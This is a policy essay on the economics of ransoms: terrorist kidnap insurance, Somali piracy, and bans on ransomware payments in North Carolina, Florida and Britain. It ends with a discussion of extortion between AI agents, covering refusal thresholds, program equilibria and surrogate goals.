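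The section probably did little to reduce ransoms, because insurers already refused to reimburse those paid to terrorists. While the bill was before Parliament, the Home Office's *Counter-Terrorism and Security Bill Factsheet* said there was "no suggestion" that British insurers had been reimbursing such payments. Hiscox, a leading kidnap insurer, said its policies already excluded them. The rating agency A.M. Best did not expect to change any insurer's rating, according to Insurance Journal (2014). These statements predate the Act, so they don't measure its effect.

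Critics worried more about side effects. RUSI warned that insurers might stop offering cover wherever terrorists operate, or lose business to foreign rivals. The government could then lose useful intelligence, because insurers consult the authorities when they have doubts about a claim. The law firm HFW, in its briefing *Counter Terrorism and Security Bill ransom payments* (2014), feared that hostages' families could lose access to professional help.

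### Ransoms at sea

Somali pirates hijacked ships and held the crew, vessel and cargo for ransom. Shipowners could legally pay, and could buy insurance to cover the ransom. The English Court of Appeal ruled that paying such ransoms was lawful in a case over the *Bunga Melati Dua*, a tanker the pirates had captured. Pirates hijacked 179 ships off Somalia and the Horn of Africa between April 2005 and December 2012, according to the World Bank's *Pirate Trails*.

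The yearly figures below come from PortNews, HFW's *Piracy off Somalia*, gCaptain's *By the Numbers*, Officer of the Watch's *Economic Cost of Somali Piracy for 2012* (2013) and Bloomberg's *Cost of Somali piracy fell 13% in 2012* (2013). Most are originally from Oceans Beyond Piracy, an American non-profit project.

| Year | Average ransom | Total ransoms | Hijackings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | $150,000 | not given | not given |
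| 2007 | about $600,000 | not given | not given |
| 2009 | not given | not given | 47 |
| 2010 | $4 million to $5.4 million | about $238 million | not given |
| 2011 | about $5 million | about $160 million | fewest since 2007 |
| 2012 | lower than in 2011 | about $32 million | half as many as in 2011 |

The 2010 total is probably too high. Ransoms for the last three years in the table add up to $430 million, but UNODC's *Pirate Trails tracks dirty money resulting from piracy* (2013) estimates that ransoms from 2005 to 2012 totaled between $339 million and $413 million.

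In Shortland's own example of ransom inflation, payment was legal and private payers were free to bargain, yet the average ransom rose more than thirtyfold between 2005 and 2011. Negotiations also got longer, so slow bargaining did not keep the price down. Shipowners had valuable ships sitting idle, and pirates had little to fear from the police ashore. Shortland argues that a few very large ransoms set off the boom. This is compatible with the longer negotiations, because a high price agreed quickly in one case could make pirates hold out for the same price in the next.

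### Why Somali piracy collapsed

Hijackings halved in 2012, while shipowners were still free to pay ransoms. ISS Africa attributes the drop to naval patrols, safety measures by shipping companies, and Somali communities and maritime police who closed the pirates' bases on land. The share of ships in the region with armed guards rose from 30% in 2011 to about 50% in 2012, according to Bloomberg.

Attempted attacks fell by more than 70%, so the main change was that pirates attacked less often, not that guards defeated a larger share of attacks. For example, suppose pirates attack 100 ships in one year and capture 20. If attacks fall by 70% and captures by 50%, they attack 30 ships the next year and capture 10, so their success rate rises from a fifth to a third.

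The fall may have happened because guards deterred pirates from attacking, navies broke up gangs before they reached a ship, or pirates lost the bases they needed to hold captured crews. Guards can fully explain the fall only if they also protected the half of ships that had none, which could happen if pirates couldn't tell which ships had guards. These changes overlapped, and the figures here don't separate their effects. All of them made piracy more expensive, riskier or less likely to yield a ransom, without any law against paying.

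But this success was expensive. Piracy still cost the world economy about $6 billion in 2012, nearly 200 times the ransoms paid that year. According to Officer of the Watch, only 0.6% of that money went to long-term prevention, and the rest went to measures that shipping companies and governments had to keep funding.

Piracy off Somalia has recently increased again. Abdi and Li's *Int'l maritime body cautions vessels off Somalia coast* (2025) reports that pirates hijacked three vessels there in the first half of 2025 and took 26 crew members hostage. They hijacked four more in April and May 2026, according to Bernama's *IMB Warns Vessels Off Somalia Coast Amid Piracy Resurgence* (2026). By late August there had been at least 15 attacks that year in the seas around Somalia, the most since 2013, according to AFP's *Piracy attacks off Somalia surge in 2026* (2026). That is far below the 47 hijackings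 of 2009. In the first half of 2026, piracy and armed robbery at sea fell worldwide to their lowest level since 1992, according to ICC's *Maritime piracy incidents fall to lowest since 1992, but risk remains* (2026).

DW's *Somali piracy disrupts global shipping and trade routes* (2026) links the resurgence to ships that now sail around Africa to avoid conflicts in the Middle East. ISS Africa notes that two recently hijacked ships had no armed guards. Shipowners could also pay ransoms during the quiet years, so that alone can't explain the increase.

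### Does orderly payment sustain the trade?

Critics of kidnap insurance object that it gives criminals a dependable income. Boggan (1998) reported in *Kidnappings cost Lloyd's millions* that Lloyd's insurers were covering tens of millions of dollars in secret ransoms, against government policy. One insurer said it regularly paid out more than $10 million a year. Insurers want kidnappings to be rare and cheap, but nobody would buy their cover if kidnapping disappeared.

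Shortland and Tom Keatinge reply in RUSI's *Closing the Gap* that a ban that some governments ignore makes ransoms larger. Officials who negotiate secretly with terrorists can't easily share information about what others have paid or track the money afterwards. Unlike private payers, they also have no obvious limit on what they can afford. The Home Office put the average ransom at $2.7 million to $2.9 million per Western hostage, many times what most criminals demand.

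That comparison exaggerates the benefit of private bargaining, because most victims of criminal kidnapping are not Westerners with rich governments. For another comparison, the ships that Somali pirates hijacked in 2009 had about 18 crew members on average, so a $5 million ransom came to roughly $270,000 per sailor. This was about a tenth of the terrorist figure, even though it also bought back the ship and cargo. But it was still far more than an ordinary kidnapping gang could expect, so private bargaining doesn't guarantee low ransoms when kidnappers are able to wait.

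Shortland and Keatinge would prefer that every government obey a worldwide ban on concessions to terrorists. Because they think governments aren't ready for that, they suggest legalising private ransoms in terrorist cases, possibly with international bodies to monitor the payments and keep them small. If private negotiators cut the average ransom from $2.8 million to $280,000, a terrorist group would need ten times as many ransoms to earn the same income. At that price, many more families and employers could afford to pay.

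## Bans on ransomware payments

Kidnap insurers keep ransoms small and negotiate slowly, but this approach is harder to apply to ransomware because the attacker has no hostage to guard. A few governments have turned to bans instead. North Carolina and Florida forbid public bodies from paying, and on 3 December 2026 Britain announced a wider ban, which is not yet law. Far fewer victims seem to be paying even without a ban, but criminals claim more attacks than ever.

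### Why cheap attacks are hard to deter

Under the earlier formula (pR + V > c + qS), a kidnapping gang that demanded 100 gave up once fewer than 30% of families paid. Suppose a ransomware attack costs 1, the ransom is still 100, and the police can't reach the attacker, so qS is 0. The attack is then profitable if more than 1% of victims pay. If 30% pay now, a ban would have to stop more than 29 of every 30 current payers before attackers lost money.

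Those numbers are invented, but real ones are similar. Attackers can buy access to a victim's network from other criminals, and Poddar (2026), in *Ransomware attacks soar as hackers pivot to small businesses*, reports that the price fell from $1,427 in 2023 to $439 in 2026. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* puts the median ransom in 2025 at nearly $60,000, enough to buy access for about 137 attacks. Attackers have other costs too, such as labour and storage for stolen data, but even if an attack cost ten times the price of access, they would break even if about 7% of victims paid.

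Ransomware groups face low expected penalties because most of those that attack Britain are based in Russia, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*. Britain has imposed sanctions on 63 Russian-speaking ransomware criminals since 2024, but sanctions don't imprison them.

Stolen data can also be worth something to an attacker when the victim refuses to pay. If the attacker in the example could sell the data for 2, V would exceed the cost of the attack, and no ban could deter the attacker.

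A company that pays criminals to delete stolen data can't check that they have deleted every copy, whereas a kidnapped person's family can see that their relative is home. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that when police took down LockBit, a leading ransomware group, in February 2024, they learned that it had kept data it had promised victims it would delete. In June 2026 attackers stole customer records held by Klue, a software company. Someone reportedly paid to have the records deleted, but a separate criminal group still had samples and the victims' names.

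The 1% threshold exaggerates the difficulty in one way, because criminals often spend many hours exploring a network by hand, even though getting into it may be easy. Suppose a gang has access to 50 networks but time to exploit only ten. It has good reason to skip any organisation it knows can't pay, so a ban could protect the organisations it covers. But the gang would still attack ten organisations, so the total number of attacks would not fall.

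### North Carolina and Florida

North Carolina was the first American state to ban ransomware payments by public bodies. The North Carolina General Assembly's *State entities and ransomware payments* (2021) covers state agencies, cities, counties, state schools, community colleges and the state university. These bodies may not pay an attacker who has encrypted their data or "otherwise communicate" with one, and must instead consult the state's information technology department.

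Rob Main, the state's chief risk officer, defended the ban in The Record's *An inside look into states’ efforts to ban gov’t ransomware payments* (2022). He argued that it spares victims from deciding whether to pay, so a state task force can proceed with recovery. But the ban on communication stops victims from talking to the attackers to gain time or learn what they took. The law also seems not to cover attackers who only steal data and threaten to publish it, because it describes attackers who encrypt data and offer to decrypt it.

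Under Florida Statutes' *Ransomware incident compliance* (2023), a state agency, county or municipality "may not pay or otherwise comply with a ransom demand". The Florida House of Representatives' *An act relating to cybersecurity* (2022) defines a ransomware incident to include threats to publish data, but only if the attacker introduced software to get at the data. The definition might not cover a thief who talked an employee into handing over a password. The ban also doesn't cover schools. Benjamin Wanger, a lawyer quoted in StateScoop's *Time will tell if states’ ransomware payment bans curb threat*, thought this sensible because a school that couldn't pay might have to rebuild all its systems. In 2021, a Texas school district paid nearly $550,000 to recover its data and keep it private.

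Neither ban sets out a penalty for a public body that pays. Main said North Carolina's ban allows no exceptions, but Ron Pierce, who runs an IT consultancy there, expected the state to pay anyway if attackers disabled an emergency call centre. This is the same time inconsistency problem, and attackers can foresee it too.

A ban can also give criminals another way to extort victims who pay. Allan Liska, a ransomware analyst at the security firm Recorded Future, described a school that pays secretly and records the ransom as a consultant's fee. The attackers can then demand more money to keep the illegal payment quiet.

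Some supporters hoped the bans would move attacks elsewhere. According to Route Fifty's *NC prohibits agencies from paying ransoms* (2022), lawmakers in North Carolina and Pennsylvania suggested that attackers would look for victims in other states. If they were right, the bans would protect those states without reducing ransomware overall.

Brett Callow, an analyst at the security firm Emsisoft, doubted that they would do even that. He argued that foreign attackers may not be able to tell an American public body from a company, and that attackers have an interest in continuing to hit states with bans so that other states don't copy them. The second argument is weaker because ransomware gangs compete with one another. A gang that kept attacking victims who couldn't pay would be using its own time to discourage new bans, while its rivals shared the benefit.

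The early figures from North Carolina don't show a deterrent effect. According to Government Technology's *Experts Remain Divided on N.C. Ransomware Payment Ban* (2022), ransomware attacks hit ten public bodies there in the first half of 2022, and none of them paid. At that pace, the year would have ended with 20 attacks, compared with 17 in 2020, the state's worst year, and fewer in 2021.

These numbers are too small to show that the ban failed either. A state that averages 17 attacks a year would, by chance, have 12 or fewer in about one year in seven. Some of the ten attacks may also have come before the ban, which Government Technology dates to November 2021 but the law firm Hunton (2022) dates to 5 April 2022.

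Schools offer a better test, because North Carolina bans them from paying and Florida does not. If bans deter attackers, attacks on schools should have fallen in North Carolina relative to Florida. Neither state allows city governments to pay, so attacks on them should have followed similar trends in both.

To run this test, researchers would need several years of attack figures from before and after the bans, counted the same way in both states and including attacks where nobody paid. They would also need figures for private companies and neighbouring states, to see whether attackers had switched to those targets. Outsiders would struggle to assemble the data, because North Carolina, citing security, declined to tell reporters which public bodies had been attacked in 2022.

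### Britain's plan

The British government already refuses to pay ransoms for its own departments. In January 2025 it proposed extending that rule to all public bodies and to operators of critical infrastructure, such as power stations. The Home Office's *Government response to ransomware legislative proposals* (2025) reports that 72% of respondents to its consultation supported the ban and 60% thought it would deter attacks on the bodies it covered. Only 233 people and organisations completed the survey, and they chose to take part, so these figures don't measure public or expert opinion.

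The Home Office also consulted on a system under which private victims would report their intention to pay and officials could block the payment. Opinion was divided, with 47% of respondents supporting an economy-wide version. Respondents worried that officials might take too long to decide and that attackers might move to any sector left out.

The UK government said in July 2025 that it would go ahead with the ban on ransom payments by public bodies and critical infrastructure, but the plan then seemed to stall. Computer Weekly's *Ransomware bans won't stop ransomware. Resilience might* noted that the ban was missing from the 2026 King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for new laws. On 3 December ministers said they would put the ban in the National Security Bill. They gave no timetable and didn't explain how they would enforce it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans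 Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms*. Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026) cites a BBC report that bodies that pay will face sanctions, including fines.

| | North Carolina | Florida | Britain (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State agencies and local government | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Schools | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
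| Private infrastructure operators | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Theft of data without encryption | Apparently not covered | Covered if the attacker used software | Covered, according to the BBC |
| Talking to attackers | Forbidden | Not expressly forbidden | Not mentioned |

At a RUSI workshop in early 2025, some of the 38 participants doubted that the ban would do much to reduce attacks, because most attackers don't choose Britain in particular. Britain probably has fewer than a tenth of the world's ransomware victims. If it has 6%, and the ban covers a sixth of those, one victim in 100 worldwide would be unable to pay. If 29% of all victims had been paying, that rate would fall to about 28.7%, and an attacker who picked targets at random wouldn't notice the difference.

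The ban could still protect the bodies it covers if attackers learn to avoid them. James Neilson, an executive at the security company OPSWAT, expects gangs to turn to organisations that can still pay. Respondents to the consultation disagreed about whether the ban should cover suppliers. If the government leaves them out, an attacker could disrupt a hospital by attacking a private company that processes its blood tests, and the company could legally pay.

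The government also plans to make medium and large companies report attacks within 72 hours and tell the authorities if they pay, according to CNA's *Britain to ban ransom payments, tighten cyberattack reporting rules*. This would provide much better evidence than Britain has now, and it would cover victims who refuse to pay as well as those who pay. Australia has required businesses with a turnover above A$3 million to report ransom payments since May 2025, but payment counts alone can't show what share of victims refuse.

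If a ban on ransom payments and a duty to report attacks start on the same day, recorded attacks could rise even if the ban works. Suppose Britain has 1,000 attacks a year and victims report 30% of them. If the ban cuts attacks to 700 but the reporting duty raises the share reported to 90%, recorded attacks would rise from 300 to 630, and the ban would seem to have backfired. The government could avoid this by starting the reporting duty a year or two before the ban.

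### Fewer victims are paying

Victims' own decisions provide some indirect evidence about bans. If refusing to pay deters attackers, attacks should have fallen as payment became rarer.

Most of the figures come from companies that stand to gain if customers believe that ransomware is a serious threat that the right services can defeat. Coveware handles ransomware incidents for victims and belongs to Veeam, which sells backup software. Chainalysis sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, and Sophos sells security software.

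FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025) counts incidents that banks and other financial firms report to the US Treasury. Only 176 of its 7,395 reports concerned victims who did not pay, so FinCEN mostly counts payments rather than attacks.

The table lists FinCEN's incidents alongside Chainalysis's estimates, which come from IBM's *Ransomware payouts hit all-time high, but that’s not the whole story*, The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*, Computing and Poddar. I calculated the 2021 total and the 2024 number of claimed attacks from the changes these sources report.

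| Year | Incidents (FinCEN) | Total ransoms (Chainalysis) | Payment rate (Chainalysis) | Attacks claimed on leak sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,403 | about $983 million | not given | not given |
| 2022 | 1,206 | $567 million | 78.9% | not given |
| 2023 | 1,512 | $1.1 billion | 72.2% | not given |
| 2024 | 1,476 | $892 million | about 63% | about 5,300 |
| 2025 | not given | $820 million so far | 28–29% | nearly 8,000 |

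Press reports said that total ransom payments fell by 8% in 2025, but that drop may disappear as Chainalysis identifies more payments from that year. The company first put the 2024 total at $813 million and later raised it to $892 million, and it expects the 2025 total to reach about $900 million. The total therefore probably hardly changed, even though the payment rate more than halved.

Coveware's clients have also become less willing to pay. About 85% of victims paid in 2019, according to Briefly's *No one pays ransomware demands anymore*. Coveware's figure for early 2024 was 28%, according to Paganini's *Ransomware payments hit record low* (2025). It was 23% in the third quarter of 2025 and reached a new low in the second quarter of 2026. Among victims threatened only with the publication of stolen data, the rate fell from 19% to 15% between those two quarters.

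The companies agree that payment has become less common, but Chainalysis's payment rate for 2024 is more than twice Coveware's. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), however, found no real decline among victims whose data attackers had encrypted. Of these victims, 48% paid, close to the four-year average of 50%. The survey covered 2,158 IT and security managers in 17 countries, according to Sophos' *State of Ransomware Report 2026* (2026).

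A change in the kind of attack could explain part of the difference. Suppose 50% of victims whose data is encrypted pay, but only 15% of those threatened only with publication do. If publication-only cases grew from 10% to 50% of the total, the overall payment rate would fall from 46.5% to 32.5%, even though victims in each group were as likely to pay as before.

Figures on how often public bodies pay also conflict. Sophos found that 72% of state and local governments paid, more than any other sector. In Liska's data, American state bodies were among the victims least likely to pay. If he is right, North Carolina's ban prevented few payments, so attackers had little reason to respond to it.

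### Attacks did not fall with payments

In 2022, total ransoms fell by about 40% and the number of incidents FinCEN recorded fell by 14%. IBM attributes the fall in ransoms to a drop in attacks, which would mean that attacks fell first, not that lower ransoms deterred attackers. Both ransoms and incidents rose again in 2023. In 2024, the value of the payments FinCEN recorded fell by a third, while incidents fell by only 2%. Police had disrupted two of the biggest groups, ALPHV/BlackCat and LockBit, between December 2023 and February 2024, so victims' refusals to pay may have contributed little to the fall in payments.

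The clearest test came in 2025, when the payment rate more than halved and claimed attacks rose by half. If 2025's ransoms reach $900 million, the average income per claimed attack fell from about $167,000 to $113,000. Even after this large drop, it was more than 250 times the price of access to a victim's network. The increase in attacks is consistent with most attackers being far from giving up.

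The attack figures, however, are based on ransomware groups' own claims, which they post on public "leak sites" to pressure victims. A group can invent victims to look successful or list old ones again, while a victim that pays quickly may never appear. False claims could also make the payment rate look too low. If 2,320 victims paid out of 8,000 claimed attacks, the rate would be 29%, but if 2,000 of those attacks never happened, it would be about 39%.

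Attackers have adapted to refusals to pay in opposite ways. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes Akira, a group that attacks many medium-sized companies and demands fairly small ransoms, which victims are more likely to pay. Other groups target large organisations that are harder to break into. A member of the Medusa group offered a BBC employee 15% of a future ransom in return for access to the BBC's network. Members of Silent Ransom, which targets law firms, have walked into offices pretending to be IT staff. Silent Ransom's large ransoms helped push the average payment in Coveware's data to $1.88 million in the second quarter of 2026, while the median was $150,000.

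Coveware thinks shrinking profits are forcing attackers to use these more expensive methods. If so, voluntary refusals to pay have both raised the cost of an attack and cut its reward, which should eventually drive some criminals out. The number of claimed attacks does not yet show this happening.

A ban would also affect victims who still pay today. Those who refuse now are probably the ones best able to recover without paying, and attackers can look for weaker organisations that still pay. A well-enforced ban on everyone would leave few such organisations. We therefore can't infer from the trend since 2019 what would happen if almost nobody paid, but the trend does suggest that a moderate fall in payment isn't enough.

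### Backups and insurance

In two theoretical models, backups look more promising than refusing to pay on principle. *On the Economics of Ransomware* (Laszka, Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) models companies that decide how much to invest in backups and, if attacked, whether to pay. It examines how far backups across a whole industry could deter attackers.

A simplified example shows why companies may buy too few backups. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of an attack each year and the ransom is 60. Rebuilding its systems would cost 100 without a backup and 45 with one, and a backup costs 2 a year. Without a backup, the company would pay the ransom, so its expected loss is 6 a year. With one, its expected loss is 6.5, including the price of the backup, so it doesn't buy one. But if every company had a backup, none would pay the ransom. If attackers then gave up, each company would lose only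 the 2 a year it spends on its backup. A subsidy of slightly more than 0.5 a year per company would be enough to persuade them to buy backups.

A ban would have a similar effect. A company that couldn't pay would have to rebuild. Without a backup, it would expect to lose 10 a year, so it would now choose the backup. A ban could therefore reduce the harm from attacks by making organisations prepare, even if attackers didn't know about it.

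Galinkin (2021) reaches a similar conclusion in *Winning the Ransomware Lottery*. He treats attackers as people buying lottery tickets and uses data from real attacks to estimate their average profit from ransom size, the cost of an attack and the chance of payment. He finds that off-site backups, with government incentives to adopt them, are the most promising way to reduce that profit. He later told Government Technology that without investment in backups and stronger systems, North Carolina's ban could lead to permanent data loss.

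The state's ban came with no money for cybersecurity. Liska thinks such bans are popular with lawmakers because banning payments costs nothing, while many small towns don't have even one full-time security employee. Britain has promised £90 million alongside its ban, but the money is for small and medium-sized businesses, most of which the ban won't cover.

Backups also do less to deter attackers when attacks are cheap. If each attack costs 1 and the ransom is 60, attackers still profit when just one company in 50 has no backup and pays.

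Cyber insurance can make payment more attractive. According to StateScoop, a ransom is often cheaper for an insurer than rebuilding a client's network. In the example, the insurer of a company without a backup would save 40 by paying. Unlike the kidnap insurers at Lloyd's, cyber insurers have no shared arrangement for punishing a firm that overpays. If a ban stopped them from paying ransoms, their claims would grow, giving them a reason to charge more or require clients to keep backups. Insurers could require backups without a ban. A New York state senator told The Record in 2022 that some insurers had already said they would stop paying claims because so many organisations had poor security.

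### Banning payment by everyone

The argument for a complete ban is that it avoids the weaknesses of partial ones. If nobody in a country may pay, attackers can't simply switch from its hospitals to its companies, and they don't need to work out whether a victim is a public body to know that the ban applies. Only a complete ban could plausibly bring the payment rate near 1%, and only if other countries joined in.

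A ban would need serious penalties. McDermott Will & Emery's *Ransomware* describes a New York bill that would have forbidden any business in the state to pay a ransom, with civil penalties of up to $10,000. A company that could save $400,000 by paying instead of rebuilding would treat that fine as a small added cost. But heavier penalties would give victims a stronger reason to hide attacks, and a cryptocurrency payment is easier to conceal than a large cash payment.

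The Ransomware Task Force, an American group with White House backing, said in 2021 that governments should discourage payment as far as possible, but its members couldn't agree on a ban. The task force's co-chairs argued in *Roadmap to Potential Prohibition of Ransomware Payments* (2024) that the United States was not ready for a ban. They wanted the government to help organisations prepare, to support victims and to disrupt the criminals before it considered one.

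Ransomware attacks are cheap, which strengthens the case for delaying a ban. When a ban begins, attackers don't know whether victims will obey it, and they can find out cheaply by continuing to attack. An attacker who spends 1 on each of 200 victims breaks even with two ransoms of 100. The other 198 victims would suffer while attackers found out, and those without backups would suffer most. But a government that waits until every organisation is ready may wait forever, because organisations that can still pay have less reason to prepare. Setting a firm date for the ban several years ahead would give them both a reason to prepare and time to do it.

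Hospitals are the hardest case for a ban. Several respondents to the British consultation wanted exceptions where a ban could have severe consequences, as in hospitals and schools. If a hospital can't pay to recover its patients' records, a patient may die because of a rule meant to protect other hospitals. But if a ban exempted hospitals and stopped councils and companies from paying, attackers would know that hospitals could still pay, and a gang with limited time would have good reason to concentrate on them.

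Deciding on exemptions case by case creates a different danger, because it can reward attackers for doing more damage. A bill that passed Pennsylvania's Senate in 2022 would have allowed public bodies to pay if the governor declared a disaster emergency. Attackers who knew this would have had a reason to cause a disaster. It would be safer to allow no exemptions and have the state guarantee emergency staff, spare systems and tested backups for every hospital before the ban begins. The guarantee would cost far more than passing a law, but without it a government is unlikely to enforce the ban when patients are at risk.

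## What the record implies for extortion between AI agents

People still carry out much of a ransomware attack, and people decide whether to pay. AI agents, programs that act on behalf of a person or organisation, could eventually do both. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which Bob has handed some of his business decisions to an agent. Another agent, Alice, threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. If Bob's agent refuses, Alice may waste her money just to hurt him.

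The kidnapping and ransomware cases were not between AI agents. They can suggest which conditions for deterrence would be easier or harder to meet between agents, but any conclusion from them about Alice and Bob's agent is an inference.

### How many agents must refuse

Suppose a threat costs 1 to make, the concession is worth 100, and carrying out a refused threat costs another 2. If a share y of targets yield, the threatener's average profit per threat is

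100y − 1 − 2(1 − y) = 102y − 3

Threats are therefore profitable whenever more than about 3% of targets give in. Raising the share that refuse from 50% to 95% would cut the threatener's profit per threat from 48 to 2.1, but wouldn't give it a reason to stop. If 98% refuse, it loses 0.96 per threat.

The threatener gains nothing directly from carrying out a refused threat. It accepts the loss of 2 so that later targets will believe its threats. If it could bluff undetected, making threats would be profitable whenever more than 1% of targets yielded.

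Criminals who used agents to extort people would also save labour. A ransomware gang that no longer had to choose which networks to exploit would have less reason to skip organisations that can't pay, so a ban on ransom payments by public bodies alone would protect those bodies less.

The risk of punishment or of losing honest trade could make threats less attractive. If the authorities had a 1% chance of catching the threatener's owner and imposed a fine of 250, the expected penalty of 2.5 per threat would turn the profit of 2.1 into a loss. If the threatener could have earned 50 from ordinary trade with the target, and a refused threat ended that trade, threats would be profitable only when more than about 35% of targets yielded. Agents that deal repeatedly with known partners may therefore be easier to protect than agents that deal with strangers.

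### Finding the agents that yield

Refusal by 98% of agents deters only a threatener that can't find out which ones yield. Suppose 20 of 1,000 agents yield. Threatening all of them loses the threatener 960 in total, but threatening only the 20 gains it 1,980. A threatener that doesn't know which agents yield could threaten all 1,000 once, then threaten the 20 that gave in again, and would be 1,020 ahead after the second round.

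An extorting agent could also profit from an unreliable clue to which agents yield, such as which company supplied them. If the clue picked out 16 of the 20 agents that yield and 98 of the 980 that refuse, the extorting agent would gain 1,290 by threatening those 114.

This kind of selection also benefits agents that refuse, 882 of which never receive a threat in the last example. Kidnappers often seem to take whoever is available, so a government that refuses to pay may do little to protect its own citizens. By contrast, an agent whose policy threateners could recognise would get much more of the benefit of refusing, so its owner would need less persuading to adopt it.

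Many agents may also be copies of one model. A developer whose model responds to thousands of threats has a reputation to protect, unlike a single family facing a ransom demand. The developer would also bear more of the harm that each concession does to later targets, at least if its customers blamed it for the threats they received.

Copies share weaknesses too. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model yields, and all 1,000 agents run on that model and respond identically. The threatener can test one copy, at an average loss of 0.96. If that copy yields, the threatener can make another 98,901 from the other 999. On average, the threatener gains about 1,977 this way, even though each agent is 98% likely to refuse. The developer could correct the weakness in every copy at once, but perhaps only after the threatener had exploited it.

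### Refusals that a threatener can read

Kidnappers have often doubted governments' promises to refuse demands, sometimes because governments had secretly broken them. Instead of just promising that an AI agent will refuse, its owner might let others inspect its policy. Game theorists study an extreme version of this, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's source code before acting. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

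*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) illustrates the idea with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A program called CliqueBot cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots therefore cooperate, and if either player switched to another program, the other player's CliqueBot would defect.

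CliqueBot does not cooperate if the other program differs from it by a single character. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes a more flexible program, FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots can cooperate even though each is analysing a program that is analysing it.

A target of extortion could submit a program that refuses every threat. A threatener that read the program would see that it had nothing to gain by threatening the target. But the threatener can also submit a program, one that is certain to carry out its threat.

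The computer scientist Tennenholtz proved in 2004 that when players act through programs that can read each other, any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium if each player gets more than its minimax payoff, the level to which the other can hold it down. Suppose the target has 100 and the threatener can destroy 60 of it. The target can be sure of only 40, so it could hand over 50 in one equilibrium and almost nothing in another. Readable programs make both sides' promises believable, but they don't determine whose promise prevails.

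It is also much easier to read a short program than a modern AI model. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives machine-checked proofs of what happens when any two of eight small programs meet. Nobody can yet prove what a large language model will do in every negotiation. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) avoids this problem by having language models write programs that play for them, and regulators or security teams can audit those programs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies* uses language models as approximate interpreters of each other's policies. An approximate reading might be enough for ordinary trade, but in the example above, threats become profitable if exceptions occur in 3% of cases.

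Even an extortionist who could read the agent perfectly would not know what its owner will do. After the agent refuses a threat, the owner might overrule it, change its instructions or pay through another channel. This is the time inconsistency problem again. The owner could make the refusal fully credible only by giving up the power to intervene, which would be dangerous if the agent had misjudged the threat.

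### Concessions that don't look like payments

A ban on concessions between AI agents would probably be harder to enforce than a ban on ransoms. Italian families evaded the asset freeze by finding money elsewhere, but the police at least knew to look for money. An agent could instead concede data, access to a computer system, an earlier delivery date or a lower price. An auditor who found a 10% discount in a contract would have to work out whether the agent had bargained badly, rewarded a good customer or given in to a threat.

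These concessions could be hard to find among many ordinary deals. If an agent made 10,000 deals a year and 20 contained a concession, an auditor who checked 500 at random would expect to see one, and might not recognise it.

Agents could leave better records than frightened families do, because the agents' owners can store every message. A law could require owners to report threats as well as concessions, which would give researchers the figures they lack for kidnapping. But software would first have to recognise a threat. Baumann warns in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that distinguishing threats from mutually beneficial trade is quite difficult. For example, a supplier that says it will sell to someone else unless the price rises may just have a better offer.

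### Making refused threats harmless

In 2017, Baumann proposed a different kind of protection, meant to reduce the damage when a threatener carries out a threat. CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld. The owner gives the agent a surrogate goal, something it cares about only so that threateners will target it. In Baumann's example, the goal is to prevent the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. A threatener can then threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill someone.

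Oesterheld and colleagues use a simpler surrogate, in which Bob's agent would care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending $100 on hostile advertisements. Alice would have the same chance of getting what she demanded, but if the agent refused and she burned the money, Bob would lose nothing.

In the earlier numerical example, suppose that a carried-out threat does 150 of damage to the target's owner.

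| Outcome | Threatener | Owner, ordinary threat | Owner, surrogate threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Target yields | +99 | −100 | −100 |
| Target refuses and threat is carried out | −3 | −150 | 0 |

Surrogate goals would help most when most agents refuse but threats are still profitable. If agents refuse 95% of 1,000 threats, owners lose 5,000 from the 50 concessions and 142,500 from the 950 threats that are carried out. Surrogate goals could remove the 142,500 loss, but owners would still lose the 5,000, and threats would be just as profitable.

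Oesterheld and Conitzer later generalised the idea as the safe Pareto improvement, a change to a game that leaves every player at least as well off, however they would have played the original. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) illustrates why this is useful with two people who can either take $5 each or play Chicken, in which each hopes the other will back down and both do badly if neither does. We can't say which option is better for them without predicting how they would play Chicken. We can judge the surrogate threat in the table without such a prediction, because nobody does worse in any row.

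That conclusion assumes both sides would play the changed game as they would have played the original. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states this assumption formally for games with the same structure but different labels. The assumption fails if the threatener gains from the harm itself. For example, the jihadists who killed hostages for publicity would have gained little from burning their own money.

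The threatener must also believe that the agent really cares about the surrogate. Baumann points out that an agent with a surrogate goal has a reason to hide it, since revealing it invites threats. He also wants threats against the surrogate to be as easy to make as threats against the real goal, because easier threats would make extortion more attractive and harder ones might lead threateners to return to the real goal. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* he adds that neither side will usually know exactly how attractive each threat is to the other.

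Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could follow such a policy. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, an equally expensive threat to burn money, and a pointless threat. In one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless its owner buys a listing in a business directory.

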